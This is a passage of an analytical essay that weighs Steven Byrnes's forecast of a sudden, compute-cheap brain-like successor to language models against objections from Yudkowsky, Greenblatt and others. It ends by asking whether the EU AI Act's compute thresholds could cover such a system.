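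Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, objected in 2021 that such estimates can't date anything. He argued that the compute required depends on the method. Studying the brain and today's networks shows how much compute their own methods need, but neither figure applies if developers reach AGI by a third method.

Cotra's projection allows for improving methods. It halves the price of compute about every two and a half years and includes software improvements of a similar size. This covers steady progress well, but not a reset.

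Another reply is to use the anchor to support a weaker claim. The commenter on Byrnes's post says that if AGI becomes likely around the time researchers can afford many experiments that each use one lifetime of compute, most of the lifetime anchor's probability falls within the next ten years. He doesn't say that a successor will need that much compute. When another commenter asked why he chose one lifetime instead of something closer to the compute of evolution, he replied that evolution seems extremely inefficient, but that a forecaster should give some weight to both. The other commenter noted that evolution also had far more data than one person does.

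*New Paradigms Won't Save You* defends extrapolating compute in general, on different grounds. If progress resumes where language models left off and at the same rate, as the essay predicts, the old trend will still give the right date despite the change of method. The essay adds that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. Laboratories have now scaled up, so a method discovered in 2030 could quickly get enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

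The last point is persuasive if the new method runs well on existing chips. The rest of the argument holds only if, by coincidence, the method arrives when laboratories want it and its curve joins the old method's.

Yudkowsky's objection therefore holds for most of the proposed successors, because the compute that a JEPA or a program search needs has no connection to the brain's. The objection is weaker against Byrnes, who also estimates compute from the brain but expects the successor to use the brain's own algorithm. Even then, the lifetime anchor can only date when developers could afford enough compute. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as the commenter's figure for a human lifetime, and the model fell far short of human ability. Either the anchor was too low or developers had enough compute but lacked the method.

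### Whether someone would already have found it

A much better method could make its discoverer an enormous amount of money, so one might expect somebody to have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. Besides wheels on suitcases, his examples of sudden breakthroughs are the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, the original Bitcoin, Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect, and, with some hesitation, nuclear chain reactions.

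These examples show that simple ideas can go unnoticed, but most are poor comparisons with AI. Few people were paid to improve suitcases or the shape of baseball bats, whereas companies now spend billions of dollars a year looking for better AI. Pearl's framework is a closer comparison because it settled decades of confusion among researchers who were trying to understand the subject.

Nuclear chain reactions are the most interesting case. One objection is that nobody could have produced one much earlier because the physics was missing, but Byrnes replies that missing understanding could be holding up AI in the same way. That is a good answer to the claim that the method would already exist. But physicists discovered fission in 1938, saw at once that it might lead to a bomb, and took until 1942 to produce a self-sustaining reaction, so specialists had several years' notice even though the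 breakthrough came fast.

Ryan Greenblatt's comment on the post makes a stronger argument along these lines. He expects an early version of the successor to be about a thousand times less efficient than the brain, but it might already outperform top experts at some specific tasks. Closing the efficiency gap would take time. Developers could compensate by buying more compute, but only as fast as they could build data centres and, eventually, as fast as the world could make chips. On this view, people would see the successor coming and use it well before it surpassed them.

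In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated online how suddenly AI would change the world. Christiano expects gradual change, in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

Byrnes replies that a slow transition needs an odd bottleneck, one that lets a system do impressive things but keeps it from surpassing people even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. He also thinks that once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, they can look up the details in around 100,000 neuroscience papers whenever they get stuck. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely.

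Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about an analogy with Go. Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played fairly well but were never going to beat the best professionals. Greenblatt points out that if the analogy held, language models would automate a large share of human work before the new method overtook them, and the new method would need a year or two and vast computing resources to do so. Neither outcome fits a breakthrough made on a few chips in an otherwise unchanged world.

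Both arguments may be partly right, because specialists can recognise a method's promise long before it is useful to anyone else. Language models have raised the standard so much that an early brain-like system would have trouble doing anything commercially valuable, which supports Byrnes's argument. But a researcher who tested a small system and found that it learned from far fewer examples than its rivals, and that this advantage grew with size, would have good reason to take it seriously. Any public warning would then depend on someone running such tests and publishing the results.

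### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes thinks the next method will "probably" arrive 5 to 25 years from June 2025, or between 2030 and 2050, though he adds that nobody really knows. To support the early end of that range, he notes that language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though developers had to build huge data centres and train many specialists. He doubts it will take less than five years because he thinks current research isn't far enough along.

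This forecast is more confident than it looks. If the method had a constant 5 percent chance of arriving each year, there would be only a 50 percent chance of it arriving within his range, with 23 percent before it and 28 percent after it. Byrnes expects the method "probably" within those 20 years, so he must think that the yearly chance is low now and will rise, or that it will average well over 5 percent after the first five years.

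Byrnes's most disputed estimate is that 0 to 30 person-years of research separate a system's first impressive results from superintelligence, by which he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects it to take between zero and two years. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. At the low end, a single training run might pass both points within the same week.

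He reasons that a system that learns from zero has to do the hardest part, building up human-level understanding, before it can compete with language models. After that, more neurons, higher speed and many copies would make it more capable. He also expects no commercial release before superintelligence, because training would be so cheap that the developers wouldn't need revenue, and their engineers would have more to gain from improving the system than from selling it. A developer with a secret lead might slow down to run safety tests, but he thinks this would delay progress by months, not years.

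Greenblatt disputes this for the reasons above. Another commenter accepted that the first promising system might take a lot of work but saw no argument that little work would remain after that. The commenter suggested that researchers who had only some parts of the brain's method might build an AGI that is very expensive to run or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Byrnes answered that a system missing such parts wouldn't do anything language models can't, so it wouldn't count as impressive.

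This answer makes the claim hard to test. If "impressive" means doing what the best language models can't, the starting point moves up every time those models improve, and the remaining distance to superintelligence shrinks by definition. The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years could be correct even if researchers had already spent decades on visible but uncompetitive versions, which are the ones that matter to anyone who wants a warning.

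In a note added to the post in July 2026, Byrnes stood by his estimate. He disagrees with the many people who infer from language models that any new method would need years of small improvements. He thinks this pattern is somewhat misleading even as a description of language models, and that where it is true, the improvements come from their reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't share.

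### What cheap training would do to compute thresholds

Several governments use training compute to decide which models need the most oversight. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for extra duties at 10²⁵ FLOP. The successor Byrnes describes would need about a five-hundredth of that, and training it would cost around $13,000 at the commenter's price.

If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. He thinks knowing where every giant data centre is and what it is running would help governments only slightly, because a developer could use something like ten H100s, which he considers nearly impossible to track. He is just as pessimistic about restricting the research, and cites as a precedent an algorithm whose export the United States once restricted, which spread anyway before the courts struck the restrictions down.

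The European Commission can also designate a model below the Act's compute threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it, so a successor that needed little compute wouldn't automatically be exempt. But the Commission would have to know about the model. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas officials can judge capabilities only once there is a model to examine. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and Byrnes expects superintelligence to come before any release.

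The rule would work better under Greenblatt's forecast. If the first working systems need 10²⁶ FLOP, they will be ten times over the threshold, and regulators will have some time to study them before new systems of the same ability fall below it. That period would last about a year if the compute requirement fell tenfold a year, and longer if it fell more slowly.

The Commission's count includes the compute behind copied weights, so a laboratory that built a successor on its own pretrained language model could easily exceed 10²⁵ FLOP even if it added little compute. A laboratory that started from random weights would count only its new compute. If that fell below the threshold, the rule would not cover the kind of successor that Byrnes considers most dangerous.
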